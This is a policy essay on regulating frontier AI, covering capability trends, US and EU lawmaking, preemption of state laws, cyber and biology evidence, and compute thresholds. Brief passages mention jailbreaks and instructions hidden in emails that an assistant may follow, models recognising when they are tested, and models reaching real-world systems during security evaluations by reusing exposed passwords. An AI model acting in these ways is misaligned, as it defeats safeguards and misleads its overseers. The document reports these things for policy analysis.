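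These numbers are less precise than they look, because a small error in the doubling time makes a big difference over five years. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. That is reassuring about the trend, but a 10% change either way from seven months would give anything from about 290-fold to about 1,000-fold growth. The horizons themselves are even less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, partly because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

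The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A bigger problem is that the horizon mostly measures software tasks that a computer can check. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended work. They asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America reports. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks the usual charts badly overstate what AI can do in real jobs. He compared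 horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside two AI companies, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. Naam also found the gap widening, so the real doubling time may be longer than the benchmarks suggest.

None of these measures tracks danger. A model that can finish tasks 500 times as long isn't 500 times as likely to hurt someone, and the law doesn't have to change 500-fold to keep up. A duty to report accidents works much the same for a weak model as for a strong one. Rapid progress causes more problems for rules that depend on technical details, such as the EU's compute threshold or a fixed list of risky uses.

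### Why laws come late

People usually give five explanations for the delay, some better supported than others: companies have the information, governments lack staff, industry lobbies against rules, countries fear losing to China, and too many people can block a bill.

Companies know much more about their models than governments do. *Trust but Verify* says that frontier developers hold much of the relevant technical expertise, and outsiders often depend on what developers choose to release. For instance, according to Newsroom America, METR published a study in November 2026 suggesting that AI might have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but the study was heavily redacted. Anyone deciding how urgently to regulate would want to read the redacted parts.

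Secrecy probably does more to make laws badly targeted than to make them late, because lawmakers can write a basic law without secret information. The EU left general-purpose models out of its 2021 proposal even though OpenAI had announced GPT-3, an early model of this kind, a year before. A law can also require companies to hand over information, as California's now does.

The evidence on government capacity comes mainly from Europe. The European Union said it postponed the high-risk rules mainly because the standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both late. It didn't publish staff numbers, so it's hard to say whether the authorities were late because of hiring, money or politics. The standards were the job of private standards bodies, not civil servants, and those bodies' committees rely heavily on experts from industry. In the United States, a bipartisan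 House draft from June 2026 would give CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, $100 million a year and let it pay technical experts more than usual. Its drafters evidently thought that normal government pay wouldn't attract the right people. A lack of staff can explain why a law is slow to take effect after it passes, but not why Congress hasn't passed one.

The effect of lobbying is hard to measure, even though the lobbying itself is easy to find. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Safety groups lobby too. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts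 urging Representative Lori Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

Industry groups often try to change a bill rather than block it. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, broadly supported the June 2026 draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data. In Europe, the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The EU later delayed the high-risk rules, some by sixteen months and others by twelve, but the duties for general-purpose models began on time. Because the standards were missing, the EU might have postponed the high-risk rules even without lobbying.

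Fear of China comes up constantly in the American debate. The White House's December 2025 order against state AI laws describes a race with adversaries and treats heavy regulation as a way of losing it. Representative Jay Obernolte, Trahan's partner on the June draft, said the draft would keep the United States ahead in AI. But China's own rules for public generative AI services took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. This weakens the claim that a country must choose between having AI rules and competing. It doesn't prove that regulation is harmless in a race, because China's rules deal largely with political content and probably cost developers less than a strict safety test would. Security fears can also make a government act faster, as when Washington imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026.

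The last explanation is that a bill has to get past too many people. A federal bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but none had become a frontier AI law.

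California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier laws, despite facing much the same companies and the same worries about China as Congress. They also have two legislative chambers and a governor who can veto bills, so the number of hurdles can't fully explain why Washington is behind. (California's governor vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, then signed the present law a year later.) But a bill in these states doesn't need 60% of the upper chamber, and in all three, one party controlled both chambers and the governor's office. A federal law needs support from people who disagree on the basic question of whether it should override state laws.

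### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies had lobbied for the moratorium. Senators tried to save it by tying it to federal broadband money, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The industry's lobbying wasn't enough to win a ban on state rules with no federal rules to replace them.

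The White House then tried to get a similar result without Congress. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. But an executive order can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this point within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law could implicitly override state AI laws that conflicted with it. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

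Federal pressure may still have had an effect in Colorado. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement that mainly requires giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law dropped many of the safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably weren't the only reason for the change, since the governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

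Meanwhile, members of Congress sought a deal in which companies would accept federal duties in exchange for relief from state ones. The 269-page draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and have independent verification organizations check them twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, but not how people use them. A document from Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

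Obernolte and Trahan now have a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. As written, it would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply their general laws. But on November 19, Trahan published a summary calling for "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would survive.

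Federal law already sets a floor for wages, since a state can require more than the federal minimum wage but not less. A ceiling would stop states from requiring more than federal law does. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report most safety incidents, while Illinois gives them 72 hours. Illinois could keep its shorter deadline under a federal floor but not under a ceiling.

A floor is harder to apply to a whole law. Illinois has the faster reporting deadline, but the June draft required checks twice a year, while Illinois requires an outside audit only once a year. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one duty at a time. A floor would also give companies less of what they want from a federal law, because they would still have to follow the strictest state.

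Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January after the November 2026 elections, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) note in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. They expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, but think a federal standard has become more likely. President Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Juan Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute argues that Congress has a chance to pass light rules that both sides could accept, and that these could address the main worries without holding back innovation. So far Congress has passed nothing that overrides the state laws.

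### When waiting makes sense

Opponents of new rules can accept these dates and still deny that the law has failed. A legislature that waits can see which harms actually occur, and existing law still applies in the meantime, sometimes quickly. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI suspend it in the country. The authority allowed it back about a month later, after OpenAI had made changes. It acted under the EU's general privacy law, which was older than ChatGPT. But its complaints were about personal data and children's access, and it had no power to ask whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

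The EU's experience gives some support to the case for waiting. The high-risk rules, which the EU has had to postpone, date from the 2021 proposal. Lawmakers wrote the chapter on general-purpose models later, after they had seen what such models could do, and its duties took effect on schedule. Companies that spent money preparing for the original high-risk deadline now have reason to regret it. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor, thinks that the Act overregulated from the start and that the amendment made mostly cosmetic changes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) says the EU has only given itself more time.

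The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the high-risk rules cover many more products, from exam-marking software to lifts, and depend on standards that others were late in writing. The chapter on general-purpose models applies to far fewer companies and could take effect without such standards.

Delay is more dangerous when the harm can't be reversed. If an AI system sorts job applications unfairly, a later law can stop it and courts can compensate some of the applicants. Waiting a few years for better evidence may then be reasonable, although it is hard on the people who don't get jobs. But nobody can undo a pandemic, or recall a dangerous open-weight model once people have copied it. In those cases, conclusive evidence might not arrive until the disaster has happened.

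Collingridge preferred decisions that people could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong, rather than a ban on new technology until its makers had proved it safe. By that standard, the three-year expiry in the June 2026 draft was sensible. It applied to both CAISI's powers and the limits on state laws, and would have forced Congress to look at them again.

Starting early also meant that the EU, unlike Congress, already had a bill to work from when ChatGPT appeared. Negotiators had to rewrite much of it to cover general-purpose models, but they agreed on those rules about a year later, in December 2023.

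## Does frontier AI need its own law?

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the argument that most supporters of a separate law for frontier AI still use. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some worked for businesses the rules would cover.

### The 2023 argument

Anderljung and colleagues define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a very large scale. Such a model might, for example, evade human control or help a non-expert make a biological weapon. The word "could" matters because many of the rules they propose apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous. They didn't think the models of 2023 were that dangerous.

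Their argument has four premises:

- Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly.
- Developers can't reliably stop people from misusing a model that is already in use.
- Capabilities spread quickly beyond the company that first develops them.
- Building such a model takes so much money and computing power that a law would burden only a few companies.

They argue at length for the points about surprise, misuse and spread. They mostly assume the point about cost, though the case for a narrow law depends on it.

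A model's new skills can be hard to predict. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but some specific skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, have seemed to appear suddenly. Nobody can test for every possible skill. Models can also gain abilities after release without any fine-tuning, as when users discovered that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers. A safety test can therefore go out of date even if the model's weights never change.

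Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding "jailbreaks", prompts that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email, and an AI assistant that reads the email may follow them.

Capabilities spread because a model costs far more to create than to run, so many more people can misuse one than could build one. As of 2023, rivals commonly matched or beat a new result within one to two years. Leaks can spread capabilities much faster. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

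If all this is right, rules for particular industries will miss some of the worst risks. A health regulator can tell hospitals how to use an AI model, but it has no authority over an anonymous criminal using the same model. Anderljung and colleagues therefore propose three "building blocks" for regulating developers. Experts, companies and the public would develop safety standards together. Regulators would get information through disclosure, monitoring and protection for whistleblowers. Governments would make sure developers met the standards, with tools ranging from voluntary certification to fines and licences.

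They were fairly cautious about the strictest of these tools. They thought licensing might be too much of a burden for the AI of 2023, and warned that governments acting too early could lock in bad rules, slow safety research and strengthen the companies already in the lead.

### What recent models can do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release it generally because of its hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws that the software's own developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The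 model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic said that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. By October it was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified for access.

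A company benefits from making its product sound powerful, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also tested Mythos. It used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps and a human professional typically needs about 20 hours. Mythos completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. The network was small and weakly defended, and AISI warned that real targets might be harder.

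AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The designers followed many good security practices and left no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results:

| OpenAI model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
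| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The setup made the task easier. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. No human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Even so, the older model also attempted the task and never succeeded.

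The security company Irregular got more mixed results from GPT-6 Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model broke into browsers, phones and cloud databases but not into any fully hardened target. It also solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. One success depended on the test conditions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that the testers had turned off a browser's "sandbox", a barrier that normally limits the damage from such an attack.

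These results make it hard to argue that severe cyber capabilities are hypothetical. They don't show how much damage criminals will do with these capabilities, because public versions of the models have safeguards and real companies have defenders.

### Evidence of smaller effects

The best evidence on biology suggests the opposite. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little or no lab experience. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, both groups tried to learn techniques needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, working with a harmless virus.

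Only 4 of the 77 participants with AI (5%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (7%). Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% to succeed with AI and 12% without it, so they overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and novices couldn't easily spot the errors.

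However, the trial doesn't rule out that AI helped. So few people finished that the experiment had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The AI group was further ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case, because the models date from mid-2025 and a trained biologist would be better than a beginner at spotting their mistakes.

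There is now evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks from outside the laboratory. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. The agency said AI had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses they exploited were "new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Organizations that neglected basic security were in more danger, but the usual advice for defending a network still worked.

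A week later, on the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, the same agency published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements are compatible, but reading only one would leave someone too relaxed or too alarmed. In November the agency was describing what criminals were doing, often with cheap open-weight models, and in December it was describing what the best models had become able to do.

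Cheap, familiar attacks can do a lot of harm if there are enough of them, but they are a weaker argument for a frontier AI law because attackers don't need a frontier model to carry them out.

### Surprise, misuse and spread

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence more broadly, drawing on more than 100 experts, and makes no policy recommendations. It supports much of the 2023 argument, but its evidence stops before December 2025, so it does not cover Mythos or Astra.

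Bengio and colleagues say that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results don't reliably predict what a model will do in the real world. Tests of biological knowledge probably made the models in Hong's trial look more useful than they were. Tests could also miss a danger, because models have become more likely to recognize when they are being tested.

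Mythos's hacking skills are a good example of an unplanned capability. They came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, with no training aimed at hacking, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* (2026). But Anthropic noticed them before release, which is a point in favour of testing. AISI was also surprised, and its head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

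A small improvement in an AI model's skill can turn a useless hacking tool into a dangerous one. So even if sudden leaps in AI skill often reflect how people score the tests, as some researchers argue, that may not help a regulator much. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model must get every one right. A model that is 90% reliable at each step will complete the attack about 3% of the time, while one that is 98% reliable will complete it about 52% of the time. Something like this happened on The Last Ones, where the best earlier model averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Mythos averaged 22 and finished three times.

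Safeguards against misuse are improving. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests that used jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a high refusal rate isn't enough to make a product safe, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. That estimate is too high for a real service, since attempts with similar prompts tend to fail together and OpenAI also monitors suspicious accounts.

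There is strong evidence that these capabilities spread between developers. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, within months of Mythos's first success. Anthropic could keep its own model from the public, but it could not control when a competitor would catch up.

The number of developers is still small. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and they count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. But there is also evidence that capabilities spread, and if they reach many developers within a year or two, a law that covers only the leaders will soon miss models that are just as dangerous. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper on controlling AI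 through its hardware, acknowledges this problem and treats limits on the leading developers as a way to gain time, which society then has to use to prepare. So the value of a frontier law depends partly on what people do with the extra months. Anthropic's partners used theirs to look for flaws in their software, but getting everyone to install a fix is much harder than finding a flaw.

### Regulating uses instead of models

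Many critics would rather regulate how people use AI than the models themselves. The same model can write an advertisement or a fraudster's email, and the text may be identical. Rules on use can punish the fraudster without burdening the advertiser, while rules on the model burden both.

In a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that a model asked to write a phishing email usually can't detect that the email is phishing, because the harmful part is the link or attachment that the criminal adds later. An email provider that scans links has a much better chance of stopping it. On this view, a model's safety, like a kitchen knife's, depends on who is using it and what they are doing.

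Anderljung and colleagues concede that harm can depend almost entirely on context the developer can't see. They reply that rules on use work best on people who obey them. A hospital will follow a rule about AI diagnosis because it wants to keep its licence, but someone planning mass murder is already prepared to break the law. Governments also restrict some dangerous things regardless of the owner's intentions. American laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections, even if they only do research. Critics can answer that a model, unlike these pathogens and toxins, has millions of innocent users.

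Project Glasswing is evidence for both sides. Mythos was useful to Apple's security team and would have been dangerous in a criminal's hands, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But Anthropic decided who got it. Even if safety isn't a property of the weights alone, the developer controls much of the context, including who has access and how closely anyone monitors them. This is a reason to regulate the developer's conduct as well as the user's, and it is also why some people would regulate the company instead of the model.

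### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their wider view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think it is a tool that people can keep under control, and that it will change society over decades because businesses and institutions adapt slowly. They don't use the word to mean trivial, since they regard electricity as a normal technology too.

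Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy for catastrophic risk is resilience, which means making society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm, whoever causes it. Against AI-designed pathogens, for instance, a government could make DNA suppliers screen their orders, watch for outbreaks and prepare vaccines. They contrast this with nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in a few hands. In a May 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. It fails once one model leaks, while DNA screening and patched servers still work. They also argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

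*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's impact may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't show the technology is normal. It nevertheless says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, because a country facing an abnormal technology must not slow down its own defences.

A more practical objection is that resilience takes time to build, and recent progress in hacking has left little time. OpenAI's models went from never solving Zero Energy to always solving it in one generation, while a hospital can take years to replace old equipment. In September 2026, Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience. It would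 be risky to give up controls on developers in exchange for defences that nobody has funded.

The two camps are closer on policy than in their slogans. Anderljung and colleagues also want DNA companies to screen orders. Narayanan and Kapoor want better risk monitoring and treat gathering evidence as a main goal of policy, according to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of their essay. A law requiring developers to disclose what they know about risks could serve that goal. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply most strongly to licensing and to restrictions on who may have a model.

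Calling AI normal isn't an argument against regulation in general either. A legal scholar who reviewed the essay in Jotwell says its case doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. Ramzanali, who favours a new expert agency, uses the same label to argue for more rules. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* he compares cloud computing with the railroads that once controlled most coal transport, and suggests similar remedies, such as a ban on discriminating between customers.

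### Relying on existing regulators

Others say that existing law is enough, or would be if governments enforced it. Chisholm and Teachout, starting from different positions, both argue this about fraud and negligence law in general. The stronger argument is that existing regulators already have expertise that a new AI agency would have to learn from scratch. Bank supervisors know how banks fail, and drug regulators know how to judge a clinical trial. A catastrophe would also have to happen in the physical world, where existing regulators can help prevent it. For example, an attack on the power grid would have to get past the grid's security, which a regulator can already inspect and improve.

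The NCSC's November findings support this, since ordinary security measures still worked against most AI-assisted attacks. But industry regulators see a model only when one of their own companies uses it. A bank supervisor can require a bank to test its defences, but it can't make a developer reveal that an unreleased model has found flaws in the browser that every bank uses. One model can also threaten banks, hospitals and power companies at once, and each of their regulators would have reason to leave the developer to the others.

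Some harm may occur when no customer is using the model. Martin reported that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. A rule about how hospitals or banks use AI wouldn't have applied to any of these tests.

This is a good argument for giving someone authority over developers, but it doesn't show that a new agency has to hold that authority or that industry regulators should do less. Anderljung and colleagues describe frontier rules as one part of a wider set of policies and call industry rules valuable.

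### Open-weight models and China

A law that required every developer to watch for misuse and be able to withdraw a model would in effect ban powerful open-weight models. This would benefit large developers of closed models and hurt academics who study open ones, small companies that can't afford to build their own, and anyone who doesn't want to depend on a few American firms.

Supporters of frontier rules mostly accept that open models are valuable. Anderljung and colleagues call them a potentially important public good and propose delaying the release of only the most dangerous capabilities, much as security researchers keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. Open models are hard to recall, and Bengio and colleagues note that their misuse is also harder to trace.

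How much a law hurts open developers depends on what it requires. Publishing a safety plan is no harder for them than for a closed company, but they could not meet a duty to prevent all misuse after release.

The argument about China is that rules slow down only the countries that adopt them. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a model with the same capabilities a few months later, Americans face the same danger and have also lost their lead. The NCSC's finding that attackers use cheap open models makes this more plausible, because a national law can't remove a foreign model from the internet.

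But a rule has to slow developers down a lot before it can make a country lose its lead. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can afford to write reports about it, while months of waiting for official approval would be a much heavier burden. Some safety rules would also help a country stay ahead. Anderljung and colleagues suggest requiring developers to protect their models against theft, and a company loses its lead if a rival government steals its weights. A head start of a few months is also useful if defenders use it. If they don't, the critics are right that the country gets very little in return for the burden of the rules.

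### Facts and attitudes to risk

Several of these disputes are about facts, and better evidence could narrow them. Researchers could repeat Hong's trial with current models, more people and some trained biologists. AISI could run Zero Energy again with defenders on duty and safeguards switched on. Governments could measure how long open-weight models take to match the leading models, how quickly organizations install security fixes, and what companies actually spend to comply with the laws in California and the EU.

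People who agreed on all those points could still disagree about how much risk to accept. Suppose a law cost the economy $500 million a year, and the catastrophe it was meant to prevent would do $1 trillion of damage. On average, the law would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of catastrophe by 1 in 2,000. Nobody can measure such a small change in the chance of something that has never happened, so somebody has to make a judgment about who bears the burden of proof.

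Supporters of regulation think the developers should bear it, partly because the people who would die in a pandemic never agreed to the risk. Opponents reply that this reasoning can justify almost any rule, since anyone can imagine a bigger disaster. They add that delay also harms people, such as patients who wait longer for a treatment that AI could have helped find. Both objections are fair, and how much weight they deserve depends on how burdensome the law is. A person who thinks catastrophe very unlikely could reasonably accept a law that makes a few rich companies publish their safety plans, but oppose one that lets an official block a model.

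## Deciding which models and companies a law covers

Most product safety law starts from what a product is for. A regulator can test a child's car seat by strapping in a dummy and simulating a crash, because it knows how parents will use the seat. A general-purpose AI model has no single use to test. Its developer may test it on ten thousand chemistry questions and then learn that a customer has connected it to a bank's payment system, a use those tests didn't cover.

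Product law also relies on knowing where the products are and who made them. A car maker can trace most of its cars for a recall, but copies of a model cost almost nothing to make and may run inside thousands of other companies' products. The firm that builds a model is often not the one that sells the product. A startup might, for example, fine-tune another company's open-weight model and sell it to clinics as a chatbot. A model's abilities also depend on how it is used. The same weights may fail at a task when limited to one quick answer but succeed when given a web browser, a way to run code and an hour of computing time.

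Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think frontier AI is more like banking than like drugs. A drug's maker can rarely do anything to make it riskier once it has left the factory, but a bank can quickly make a safe product dangerous by running itself badly. Similarly, an AI developer that stopped monitoring its customers for misuse would make its model more dangerous even if the model's weights stayed the same.

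Regulating particular uses of AI doesn't remove the difficulty, as the EU found when it had to add separate rules for general-purpose models to its AI Act. A Texas bill from early 2025, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected someone's access to a job, a loan or another important service. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed both documents just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm helps decide who sees it.

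Lawmakers need a trigger, meaning a test for whether the law applies to a company. The main options are to base it on training compute, spending, revenue, measured capability, number of users, or the company as a whole.

### How to calculate training compute

Anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate its training compute:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

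Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

C = 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well under half of California's 10²⁶. To reach California's threshold with the same design, Meta would have had to train on about 41 trillion tokens.

The formula leaves out some of the work, such as the extra operations that long documents require. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compares the formula's estimate with a more detailed calculation for the same model. The detailed figure was 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

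A regulator can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed the chips achieved. Meta used 16,384 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they averaged 40% of that speed (the usual range is 20% to 60%), they would have needed about 67 days to train the model. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for both estimates, since a large mismatch would be a reason to investigate. The two methods can differ by up to a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses, so a model close to a threshold could fall above it by one method and below it by the other.

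The formula counts only the parameters that are active for each token. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through a small part of the network. A model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, could train on 30 trillion tokens using 9 × 10²⁴ operations. It would fall just under the EU's threshold despite having more than twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B.

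Lawyers will also have to settle what counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing power that one model uses to write training text for another, or the work engineers repeat after a run crashes. Two states could easily answer these questions differently, and then a model might be a frontier model in only one of them.

### The thresholds compared

| Law or proposal | Basic coverage | Heavier tier |
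|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, normally above 10²³ operations | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Developers of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Also more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year |
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | Above 10²⁶ operations and more than $50 million in revenue | Much as in the state laws |
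| FRONTIER Act (as introduced) | Above 10²⁶ operations | Large: more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Very large: more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | More than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | None |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the June draft's revenue test for basic coverage is new compared with the state laws. A developer with no sales would have had no obligations under that part of the draft, even if it had trained the most capable model in the world.

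The FRONTIER Act drops the revenue test for basic coverage but keeps it for the two higher tiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill measures size over the preceding 36 months and includes affiliated companies. Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it. Only very large developers would need continuing assessment by an independent verification organization.

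Four imaginary companies show how much the choice of test matters.

| Company | Yearly revenue | AI spending over three years | Largest model | California | FRONTIER Act | EU heavier tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with no product yet | $0 | $12 billion | 2 × 10²⁶ | Basic | Basic | Probably not yet |
| Growing developer | $100 million | $2 billion | 2 × 10²⁶ | Basic | Large | Yes |
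| Older firm with a smaller AI budget | $600 million | $800 million | 2 × 10²⁶ | Large | Basic | Yes |
| Technology giant | $100 billion | $50 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Not covered | Yes |

The last three companies sell their models in Europe. The startup is the most worrying case, because investors can give a company billions of dollars before it sells anything. Under both American approaches, it would have fewer legal duties than a company that spent a fraction as much on AI.

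### The EU's "systemic risk" category

The EU AI Act's heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model enters this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them.

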